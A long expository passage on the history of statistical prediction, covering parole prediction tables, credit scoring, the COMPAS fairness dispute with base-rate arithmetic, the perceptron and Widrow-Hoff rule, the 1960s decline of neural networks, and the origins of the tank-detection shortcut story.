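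The files also didn't cover the people a parole board refused, just as a bank has repayment records only for the loans it granted. Boards sometimes chose whom to release for reasons unrelated to risk. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, cites an Alabama study of 1940, when nearly twice as many Black as white prisoners won parole because white employers were writing to the board to ask for farm hands and servants. A table built from such releases would describe men whom employers wanted. Hakeem's own sample of burglars left out Black parolees.

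### How the table aged

Illinois began using Burgess's system in 1932 and 1933, and a 1933 state law provided for sociologists and actuaries to prepare a prediction for each man who came up for parole. Researchers could now compare the tables' predictions with what happened afterwards.

Schuessler describes a 1935 study that built a table from 5,683 men released from federal prisons over twelve months, then applied it to 2,838 men released in the following six. Violation rates changed steadily with the score in the first group but were erratic in the second. A later check of the 1938 Illinois table followed 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. In every score band, the actual violation rate was lower than the table predicted, by about 13% on average. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin confirmed, using 8,013 parolees, that tables could be unreliable for later groups. He proposed updating the table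 each year using violations in the first year of parole, which were a stable fraction of the five-year total, so that officials would not have to wait five years for full results.

Giving every item the same weight mattered less than critics feared. Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota parolees with and without weights, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92. Ohlin found that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21. Both results suggest that the items overlapped heavily and that none of them captured the information needed for better predictions. In the 1950s, a formula with weights fitted by least squares to data on 455 federal parolees made only about 10% fewer errors than a prediction from the overall rate.

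### Was the table a eugenic instrument?

Stevenson and Cox argue that statistical risk assessment grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that an inferior class of people, defective from birth, commits most crime. On this view, parole boards used prediction to separate the "normals", who could reform, from people who needed indefinite confinement, which would also keep them from having children. Their best evidence concerns Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, Harvard researchers who developed rival prediction tables and wanted tribunals that could lock up supposedly incurable offenders for life.

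The case against Burgess rests partly on personal associations. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, though the membership list that Stevenson and Cox cite dates from 1956. The 1924 edition of his textbook with Robert Park is stronger evidence. It reprints a passage by the eugenicist Charles Davenport about segregating "defectives" during their reproductive years, and describes Davenport as a leading student of heredity.

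The parole study gives the argument weaker support. Stevenson and Cox note that it opens with two figures, a hardened criminal bent on revenge and a widow's son who yielded to temptation, and they read the contrast as the eugenic division between incorrigible and normal people. But Burgess presents these as images held by the Illinois public, and says that most prisoners fall between them. Most of the items in the score also fit the theory poorly, because they concern a man's offence, sentence, record and circumstances, though mental age had strong eugenic associations and a psychiatrist's prognosis could easily carry the same assumptions. Stevenson and Cox are right that almost nothing in the score could reflect improvement in prison, but an unchanging record is different from an inherited defect.

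Burgess's recommendations are the hardest to reconcile with the thesis. Burgess wrote that a man with an even chance of violating parole need not stay in prison until his maximum sentence ended. The board could release him and take unusual care with his placement and supervision. Officers could spend less time on men who would succeed anyway and more on those who needed help. Burgess compared the table to the ones insurers used, and expected it to hold for large numbers of men but not for any particular man.

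Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that the eugenic influence on early risk assessment may not be obvious to a modern reader, that Burgess wrote little about biological causes, and that tainted origins do not automatically make present practice wrong. Their evidence convincingly shows that Burgess worked among eugenic ideas and took some categories from them, but it does not show that he designed the score to find born criminals.

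### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl examined a possible objection to the tables, that an experienced person who has met the prisoner can make better predictions than a sum of points. He compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical way, an expert weighs the information and forms a judgment. In the statistical way, a fixed rule uses it to place the person in a category with a known rate of outcomes. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both on the same sort of problem, such as predicting success in training, recovery from mental illness or conduct on parole. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the experts.

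Later reviews mostly agree, though the advantage is modest. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The rules were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Rules also cost less than experts and always give the same answer to the same facts.

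These results concern how to combine information, and experts may still be good at supplying it. In Hakeem's data on burglars, the item most closely related to the outcome was the prognosis that sociologists and psychiatrists made when a man entered prison. Of the men with a favourable prognosis, 73% succeeded on parole, compared with 27% of those with an unfavourable one. Meehl also allowed for rare facts that no table includes. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg, the observer should overrule the formula. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

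Doing better than an expert can also be a low standard. In 1934 Ferris Laune, an actuary in the Illinois prisons, asked inmates for their hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches for 110 of those prisoners. Burgess's method did slightly better than the hunches, and neither did much better than predicting from the overall rate.

### Credit scores and barred variables

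Lenders also began to score people from past cases. In *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941), the economist David Durand compared about 7,200 good and bad loans from 37 firms. He used Fisher's discriminant method to weight features such as occupation, time at an address and ownership of a bank account. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair Isaac, which sold scorecards of this kind to lenders. The company introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989.

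Scoring replaced loan officers who often judged applicants by sex, race or marriage, but a formula could use those features too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and an amendment in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. Sound scoring systems may still use age if they do not penalize the elderly. One of Durand's formulas gave women extra points because they repaid more reliably, and a ban on using sex would take those points away. Banning a feature also leaves in place others that correlate with it, such as an address in a segregated city.

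Parole scores came to use a narrower range of features without a general ban. Harcourt traces how they gradually concentrated on criminal history. By the 1970s the federal parole commission used a score with seven items, most of them about past offences, drug use or earlier failures on parole. California's first score had only four, and one of them was race. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* describes the original Illinois tool as using marital status, criminal and employment history, and misconduct in prison. It does not mention that the tool also counted a father's nationality and whether a man was a hobo.

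### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial scoring system that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Race is not among its inputs. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Julia Angwin and colleagues compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The figures for Black and white defendants were as follows:

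| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have received a low score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, cited the fourth row in its reply. A high score meant roughly the same risk for either group, so a judge did not need to know a defendant's race to interpret it.

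Both sets of figures are correct, and the base rates explain how. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffends. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The number of people correctly flagged is then

TPR × p × N

For every PPV people correctly flagged there are 1 − PPV wrongly flagged, so the number wrongly flagged is

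TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs and the others do not, so the false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a score that flags nobody wrongly (or catches nobody at all). With PPV and TPR both at 0.6, two invented groups of 1,000 people come out like this:

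| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, had already proved a similar result for risk scores in general. If a score means the same risk in every group, average scores cannot be equal across groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

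A court could still choose to equalize the false positive rates, but then either the share of reoffenders caught or the PPV would differ between the groups. Lowering the first group's rate from 40% to 17% while keeping its PPV at 0.6 would mean catching only 26% of its reoffenders, compared with 60% in the other group. If the score still caught 60% of reoffenders in both groups, the first group's PPV would rise to 0.78, and a flagged person in that group would be more likely to reoffend than a flagged person in the other.

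Which trade-off is worth making depends on what a flag leads to. A judge deciding whom to detain has some reason to want equal PPV, because two people with the same flag then pose about the same risk. People who would not have reoffended have a reason to care about the false positive rate, because they are the ones who would be detained needlessly. If a flag brings help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive does much less harm.

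The calculation also depends on the label being correct. ProPublica, like most researchers in this field, had to rely on police and court records, which measure recorded crime rather than crime itself. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of unequal patrols, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and some people counted in the table as correctly flagged would have no new record if they were white. Equal PPV cannot reveal this, because the same records are used both to make the predictions and to test them.

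Accuracy was a separate complaint. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right in about 65% of the Broward County cases. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well, as did untrained people recruited online who read a short description of each defendant. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to those in a court, where judges don't learn immediately whether each decision was right. The formulas then usually did better than the people.

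### Scores in use today

Gross reports that California and the federal government adopted prediction tools for parole in the 1970s and that 26 more states had followed by 2004, even as many states were abolishing parole. Stevenson and Cox describe much wider use today. American judges and officials consult scores when deciding on bail, sentences, parole, probation conditions and where to place prisoners. The inputs still include criminal records and social and economic circumstances.

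In most of these settings a person makes the final decision, at least formally. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence and the report carried written warnings about its limits. A score's practical effect therefore depends on who reads it. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before trial, and many people expected this to free low-risk defendants from jail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

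## Artificial neurons that learn from their mistakes

A parole board that refused every man with fewer than seven of Burgess's points would be adding up evidence and comparing the total with a cut-off. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed that a nerve cell does something similar. Their simplified neuron takes signals that are either on (1) or off (0), adds them up, and fires, meaning that it sends a signal of its own, if the total is high enough. In later notation, with weights w and a threshold θ, a neuron with two inputs follows this formula:

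output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise

If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the neuron fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function AND. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives OR, because one active input is enough. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such neurons can carry out complicated logical operations, but the designer had to choose the connections.

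Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted experience to set the weights. In *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he objected that earlier brain models were logical devices for carrying out particular procedures and needed unrealistically exact wiring. He assumed that the brain's wiring is largely random at birth and that learning changes the strength of the connections, an idea he took partly from the psychologist Donald Hebb. He therefore described his model with probability theory. He had already used statistics to study people. According to *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a study of his life and work, for his doctorate he analysed questionnaires in which 201 students described their upbringing and personality, and he built a special-purpose computer to compare their answers.

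### The perceptron

Rosenblatt called his model the perceptron. Its best-known physical version, the Mark I, had three sets of units:

- 400 light sensors in a grid of 20 by 20, which served as a retina
- 512 association units, each connected to up to 40 sensors
- eight response units, whose outputs were the machine's answer

The connections from the sensors to the association units were random and fixed. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the response units. Each association unit therefore detected a random feature, such as whether at least a certain number of 40 scattered points were lit, and each response unit computed a weighted sum of these features.

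The engineers stored each weight as the setting of a potentiometer, an adjustable resistor turned by an electric motor (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). The machine filled a room, and Rosenblatt considered both the motors and the wiring unworkable for larger versions.

### Correcting the weights after an error

In the 1958 model, learning did not depend on mistakes. Association units that were active gained strength, so the response that accompanied them became more likely to recur, and an experimenter could teach the machine by forcing the right response while showing it a picture. The rule that made the perceptron famous came in 1960. It leaves the weights alone when the answer is right and corrects them when it is wrong:

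new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × (label − output) × xᵢ

new θ = old θ − η × (label − output)

Here η is the step size. If the unit should have fired but did not, the rule raises the weights of the active inputs and lowers the threshold. If the unit fired when it should not have, the rule does the reverse. Inputs that were off keep their weights because they did not contribute to the error.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn OR. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, η is 1, and the cases come in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, over and over. In the first case the sum is 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the unit correctly stays off. In the second the sum is again 0 and the unit again stays off, but now the label is 1. The rule raises w₂ to 1 and lowers the threshold to −1. The unit makes three more mistakes:

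| Pass | Case | Output | Label | New weights (w₁, w₂) | New threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3rd mistake, pass 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

After the fourth correction, the sums for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last three exceed the threshold of 0, so every answer is right and the weights stop changing.

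Rosenblatt's convergence theorem applies when some setting of the weights and threshold would classify every training case correctly and every case keeps being presented. It guarantees that the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts from. Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said in an interview that he had not believed this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

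The usual proof treats the list of weights as an arrow, with −θ as one more weight on an input that is always on. Take an arrow of length 1 that solves the problem, and let γ be the margin by which it gets the hardest case right. Starting from zero with η = 1, each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of this solution. It also adds at most R² to the square of their length, where R is the length of the longest input. After k corrections, the weights have therefore moved at least kγ in the right direction, while their total length is at most R√k. The first number cannot be larger than the second, so

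k ≤ R²/γ²

For OR, R² is 3 and γ is ⅓, so the rule can make at most 27 corrections, but it needed only four. If the margin γ were 0.001, the limit would be three million, so a finite number of corrections can still take a very long time. The theorem covers only the training data, not how well the weights will work on new cases, and it does not apply when no solution exists.

### Least squares, one case at a time

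Also in 1960, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff, at Stanford University, published a rule that looks almost the same:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × (label − s) × xᵢ

The difference is that s is the weighted sum itself, before the unit compares it with a threshold. Widrow and Hoff called their unit the adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron".

Their rule is Legendre's method, applied to one case at a time. For a single case, the squared error is (label − s)². A small increase in wᵢ raises s by xᵢ times as much, so the squared error changes at a rate of −2 × (label − s) × xᵢ. To reduce the error, the weight has to move the other way, in proportion to (label − s) × xᵢ, and the 2 can be absorbed into η. The corrections balance out over the whole training data when

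Σ (label − s) × xᵢ = 0

for every weight. This is the same condition that Legendre's recipe sets for each unknown. With a small η, the weights settle close to the least-squares solution without anyone having to solve the equations.

For OR, that solution is s = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25. The sums for the four cases are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, and a cut-off of 0.5 classifies them all correctly. In the last case the label is 1 and the sum is 1.25, so the rule lowers the weights even though the answer is right. A rule that made no adjustment after a correct answer, which is how Olazaran describes the adaline, would not minimize the squared error over all the cases. However, the full rule can misclassify some cases even when a perfect boundary exists, because cases far on the right side can pull the boundary past others. When no perfect boundary exists, the full rule gives a sensible compromise,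 while Rosenblatt's rule would keep changing the weights forever.

Widrow's group also measured how many patterns a single unit can memorize. On average, a unit can reproduce randomly chosen labels for about twice as many patterns as it has weights, so one with 16 weights can usually fit about 32. Perfect performance on a training set of that size is no evidence that the unit has learned anything useful, which is why even a device this simple needs to be tested on patterns it was not trained on.

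### Exclusive-or and the limits of one unit

Some functions are impossible for a single unit. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute it, a unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

00: 0 ≤ θ

01: w₂ > θ

10: w₁ > θ

11: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2θ. These cannot both be true, so no such weights exist. On a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square. The corners where the answer is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

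Rosenblatt's rule falls into a loop on exclusive-or when the weights start at zero and the cases come in the same order as before. From the third pass on, the unit gets each of the four cases wrong in turn and ends each pass with the same weights it had at the start of that pass. The least-squares solution is no more useful, since it gives 0.5 for every case.

With two inputs, a single unit can compute all but two of the 16 possible functions, the exceptions being exclusive-or and its opposite. With three inputs it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. Researchers knew about this limit by 1961. Olazaran notes that J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a review that year, and also observed that the share of possible functions a single unit can compute shrinks towards zero as inputs are added.

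The proof applies only to a unit that receives the two inputs directly. Rosenblatt's perceptron can compute exclusive-or if it has a suitable association unit. If one association unit fires only when both inputs are on, and the response unit gives it a weight of −2, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2 × (both on) is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The popular statement that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is therefore true only of a single unit.

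In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert asked what a perceptron can compute when its association units can be complicated. They proved that this depends on how many sensors each association unit is connected to. One of their examples is parity, the task of determining whether the number of lit points is odd. For two points, this is the same as exclusive-or.

If there are n points and no association unit is connected to more than m of them, the response unit's weighted sum, averaged over all patterns with k lit points, is a polynomial in k of degree m or less. To get parity right, this average must be above the threshold for every odd k from 0 to n and not above it for every even k. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times, which requires a polynomial of degree n, so at least one association unit must be connected to every point. The Mark I's retina had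 400 points, but none of its association units could have more than 40 connections, so no amount of training could have taught it parity.

Another example is connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose a figure has three long horizontal bars, with a short vertical stroke at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece if the two strokes join different pairs of bars, and in two pieces if they join the same pair and leave the third bar over, so this is exclusive-or again. When each association unit covers only a small area, none covers both ends, so the left and right strokes contribute separately to the sum and the same contradiction follows. Minsky and Papert also proved that letting the units take in scattered points does not solve the problem, because the number of points a unit needs grows without limit as the retina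 gets larger.

None of these proofs rules out networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Hawkins had already written that multilayer networks can compute any logical function, but that there was no general way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Later methods for training hidden layers proved their judgment wrong.

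### The demonstration of July 1958

The US Office of Naval Research paid for Rosenblatt's work, and in July 1958 it presented the perceptron to the press. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a two-million-dollar general-purpose computer. The program received punched cards, each with a square on its left or right half. After 30 to 40 cards it had learned to tell the two kinds apart, and it was right in 97 of 100 trials.

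The next day the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see and write, to make copies of itself, and to "be conscious of its existence". More advanced versions would recognize people and call them by name, and translate speech from one language into speech or writing in another. According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt said translating speech needed only one more step of development, though a difficult one.

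The gap between the report and the demonstration was very large. A weighted sum can easily tell left from right, because points on the left can have negative weights and points on the right positive ones. The program did not need to recognize a square. Olazaran points out that if the cards had shown squares and triangles of about the same size, scattered at random over both halves, the perceptron could not have told them apart. It grouped pictures by how many lit points they shared, and a square on the left shared more with a triangle on the left than with a square on the right. A perceptron trained on squares at the left and triangles at the right would have learned to sort them by position, as the network of Geirhos and colleagues did with stars and moons.

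Rosenblatt knew this, and had already written in his 1958 article that a simple perceptron measures similarity by overlapping areas instead of outlines. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he listed fifteen unsolved problems and called two especially baffling: separating a figure from its background, and recognizing relations such as one object being inside another.

Dobson and Mosteirin think it is unclear who oversold the perceptron. The *Times* attributed its most extravagant sentence to the Navy, which had its own reasons to seek publicity. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the project's funding, told Olazaran that a government agency needs publicity to keep public support. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he made bold claims too. In 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas, and in 1963 he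 told a reporter that within five years a machine could do all the work of an office secretary and receptionist. Computers now recognize faces and translate speech, using networks with many layers, so on those two points his biggest mistake was the timing.

Other areas of AI also produced extravagant forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it.

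### Why the field lost support

Research on neural networks declined sharply in the 1960s. At the Stanford Research Institute, a group under an Army contract had built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period. By the time the contract ended in January 1966, the group was moving to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Widrow's group gave up neural networks at about the same time. Both changes came three years before the book *Perceptrons*, so the dates do not fit well with the best-known account, in which the book caused the decline by proving that neural networks could not work.

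Widrow told Olazaran that he stopped working on neural networks because his group could train one layer of weights but never found a general rule for training two. Members of the Stanford Research Institute group similarly said that progress was becoming harder and that they thought they had gone about as far as they could.

Minsky and Papert defended themselves along the same lines. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that progress had almost stopped before the book appeared because the field lacked adequate theories. But in an essay that same year, Papert acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research, and wrote that he and Minsky had acted partly because they believed neural networks were wasting money and effort. Minsky recalled that by 1965 other researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines that did not seem to be making progress.

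The book's arguments may have had an effect before it was published. Minsky and Rosenblatt argued at conferences from the late 1950s, and Minsky published criticisms of the perceptron in 1961. Charles Rosen, whose group worked on perceptrons at the Stanford Research Institute, believed that Minsky had seriously damaged the group's work. The early researchers whom Olazaran interviewed agreed that the criticisms had weakened the field well before 1969.

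Olazaran explains the outcome sociologically. In his thesis, he argues that scientific results can always be interpreted in more than one way, and that a controversy ends when one side gathers enough allies and resources to make its interpretation prevail. In a later article, he applies this to what he calls the official history, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks had to be abandoned. He attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own leaders and its own system for distributing money. Researchers rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. The revival is good evidence that the proofs had never settled the question.

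Olazaran's explanation accounts better for how people remembered the decline than for how it began. He argues that one side's technical superiority cannot explain why a controversy ended, because the controversy itself decides which side is considered superior. But Rosenblatt, Widrow and Minsky all agreed that nobody had a reliable way to train networks with several layers, and this was enough to make Widrow leave the field. The rivalry with symbolic AI better explains why so few people kept looking for such a method.

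Dobson and Mosteirin attribute the perceptron's loss of funding to two events in 1969, the book and a change in the law. An amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The armed forces had initially hoped the perceptron would find targets in aerial photographs, but by the 1960s Rosenblatt was presenting it as a model of the brain. After Rosenblatt died in 1971, a colleague said that his money had "melted like summer snow".

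The amendment probably explains much of what happened to Rosenblatt, whose Navy contract ended in 1971. But it cannot explain why the two Stanford groups left the field years earlier, and it applied to all military research, including symbolic AI. Dobson and Mosteirin also mention that Rosenblatt had turned to other subjects by the mid-1960s, such as trying to transfer learned behaviour between rats by injecting brain extracts.

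Their case against Minsky is strongest where they object to the tone of *Perceptrons*, which dismissed most writing on the subject as "without scientific value", and to its focus on simple networks when Rosenblatt had published work on more complex ones. Their case is weaker on the 1961 article, where they take Minsky to have claimed that perceptrons could not classify better than a coin toss. In the passage they quote, Minsky wrote that perceptrons have no means of finding better-than-chance "properties", which means features. He was objecting that random wiring is a poor way to find good features. A machine with poor features can still classify better than a coin toss, as the 97 correct answers in 1958 had shown.

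Engineers kept using the Widrow-Hoff rule through the decline, but described it differently. They used it in antennas that reduce interference, in equipment that cancels echoes on long-distance telephone lines, and in modems, where it adjusts the receiver to each line. Widrow's group kept the name "adaline" but changed what it stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element".

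## The tank-detection story and the evidence for shortcuts

The best-known story about a shortcut is set in the early days of the perceptron. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) tell it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In their account, the army wanted a neural network that could spot tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. The network also did well on pictures from both sets that they had kept out of training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, but the network failed completely on these. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

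The story is technically plausible. If all the weights of a single unit are equal, its weighted sum is proportional to the total brightness of the picture, and a threshold can then separate bright pictures from dark ones. As with the stars and moons, testing on held-out pictures from the same batch would not expose the mistake.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart argued that the network in the story had generalized, but had grouped the pictures differently than people would. To generalize as people do, they argued, it would have to share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even socialization. The story doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since photographing tanks in both kinds of weather would have removed this particular shortcut.

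The brothers called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus printed almost the same passage without that word in a book that year, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

### Versions that disagree

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about twenty versions from textbooks, lectures, newspapers and websites. Seven of them show how much the details change:

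| Told in | When it happened | Two kinds of photograph | What the network had learned | How the mistake came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | A wood with and without tanks | Sun with tanks, cloud without | The researchers took more photographs |
| 1998 | 1980s | Trees with and without tanks | Cloud with tanks, sun without | The Pentagon ordered new photographs |
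| 2002 | Gulf War of 1991 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear publicity shots or blurred spy photographs | In a trial, tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| 2006 | Not given | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds or clear sky | New photographs showed both kinds in one landscape |
| 2007 | Not given | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine or winter gloom | A demonstration for the military failed |
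| 2011 | Not given | A forest with and without camouflaged tanks | One film came out darker than the other | The researchers found out within hours |
| 2012 | Not given | A range with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | The network reported a tank that was completely hidden |

The first two versions of the tank story differ on which pictures were sunny. One man remembered hearing a version in 1984 that had pigeons instead of a neural network.

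Versions of the story also differ on how the network failed. In some, it fails on pictures outside its training data, which could mean only that it had memorized the training pictures. In others, it passes a held-out test and fails only on photographs from a different day or place. Only this second kind of failure points clearly to a shortcut.

The contradictions don't prove the story false, because people also get details wrong when they retell true events. The lack of a source is a better reason for doubt. Branwen found that writers who cite anything cite a fairly recent retelling, such as Dreyfus's, which leads to no earlier source. In 1994 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira asked readers of an online forum on computer risks whether anyone knew if it had really happened. Kaufman observes that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened.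 He also thinks the story is suspiciously pleasing, because it lets the listener feel superior to the experts. Another of his arguments assumed that such work could have begun only five to ten years before 1992, but a reader later sent him a paper from 1964.

### The tank detectors of the 1960s

The engineer Laveen Kanal, a co-author of that paper, entered the field during the excitement over Rosenblatt's perceptron. Kanal (1993) writes in *On pattern, categories, and alternate realities* that his group at General Dynamics built a perceptron-type network in 1961 and 1962. He then moved to Philco-Ford. Like Widrow, he had no well-defined way to train a network with several layers by correcting errors, so he turned to statistical methods.

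The Philco-Ford network had a first layer of threshold units, which took input from small, overlapping patches of the picture, and two further layers that combined their outputs. Kanal's group estimated each layer's weights statistically instead of adjusting them after each mistake. In a 1991 foreword, which Branwen quotes, Kanal recalled that the method recognized tanks in aerial photographs well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The money promised for further work went to a group developing optical filters.

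Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall had described the system in the 1964 paper. It mentions no failure, according to Branwen, who also thinks the photographs were taken in similar light and from too low an altitude to show clouds. The group's processing makes a brightness shortcut less likely still. Before classifying a picture, the system applied a Laplacian, which compares each point with its surroundings. In its usual digital form the calculation is

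result = 4 × (brightness of a point) − (sum of its four neighbours' brightness)

If a point has brightness 60 and its neighbours 50, 50, 50 and 60, the result is 240 − 210 = 30. If the whole picture is 40 brighter, the result is 400 − 370, which is again 30. In an earlier report, from 1962, the group noted that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

This is good evidence against the version in which the network measured overall brightness, but weaker evidence against the Dreyfus version, because sunshine also casts shadows with sharp edges and a Laplacian keeps edges. The case against shadows depends on Branwen's impression that the lighting was similar throughout.

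### A question from the audience

In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had retold the story, to say that he was its source. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk at a meeting in Los Angeles about a "random net" that learned to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He said at the talk that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, and suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say in the email whether anyone had checked this.

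Branwen combines the two recollections into one account. In it, Fredkin asked his question during a talk on the Philco-Ford system, and nobody could answer it on the spot. As people repeated the question, they began to tell it as fact, and Kanal's group could not publish a rebuttal because the Army had classified the results. Later tellers filled in missing details, such as how the researchers discovered their mistake. A version eventually reached Dreyfus and spread through his writings.

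The reconstruction is plausible, but nothing directly connects the talk Fredkin remembered with Kanal. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and the phrase "random net" fits Rosenblatt's perceptron, with its random wiring, better than a network whose designers chose the patches and calculated the weights. If Fredkin remembered correctly, the two pictures did differ in brightness, so the data had the flaw, though nobody established that the network used it.

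Other groups were working on the problem. O'Connor (2022) searched declassified Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) documents and found that the first American intelligence project on recognizing features in such photographs began before 1961. The Minos machine at the Stanford Research Institute was also a military project, and a 1989 column, *Programming Paradigms*, jokingly translated the official description of its purpose into plain English as spotting tanks in reconnaissance photographs. The choice suggests that tanks were already the obvious example.

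The most informative document is the CIA's *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report released in 2005. The contractor wanted to recognize objects whatever their position or angle in the picture. A scanner moved slits across each photograph and turned the light passing through them into a signal. Ten filters measured the signal, and a program based on the work of Widrow and Hoff learned weights for their outputs. In one experiment, the program had to tell tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects in pictures not used in training. It correctly classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, or 84.3% overall.

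These three percentages are consistent only if about five in six of the test cases were tanks, so a rule that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. The program had learned something, since it answered "tank" for 89% of the tanks and only 39% of the backgrounds, but the overall score makes it look far better than it was.

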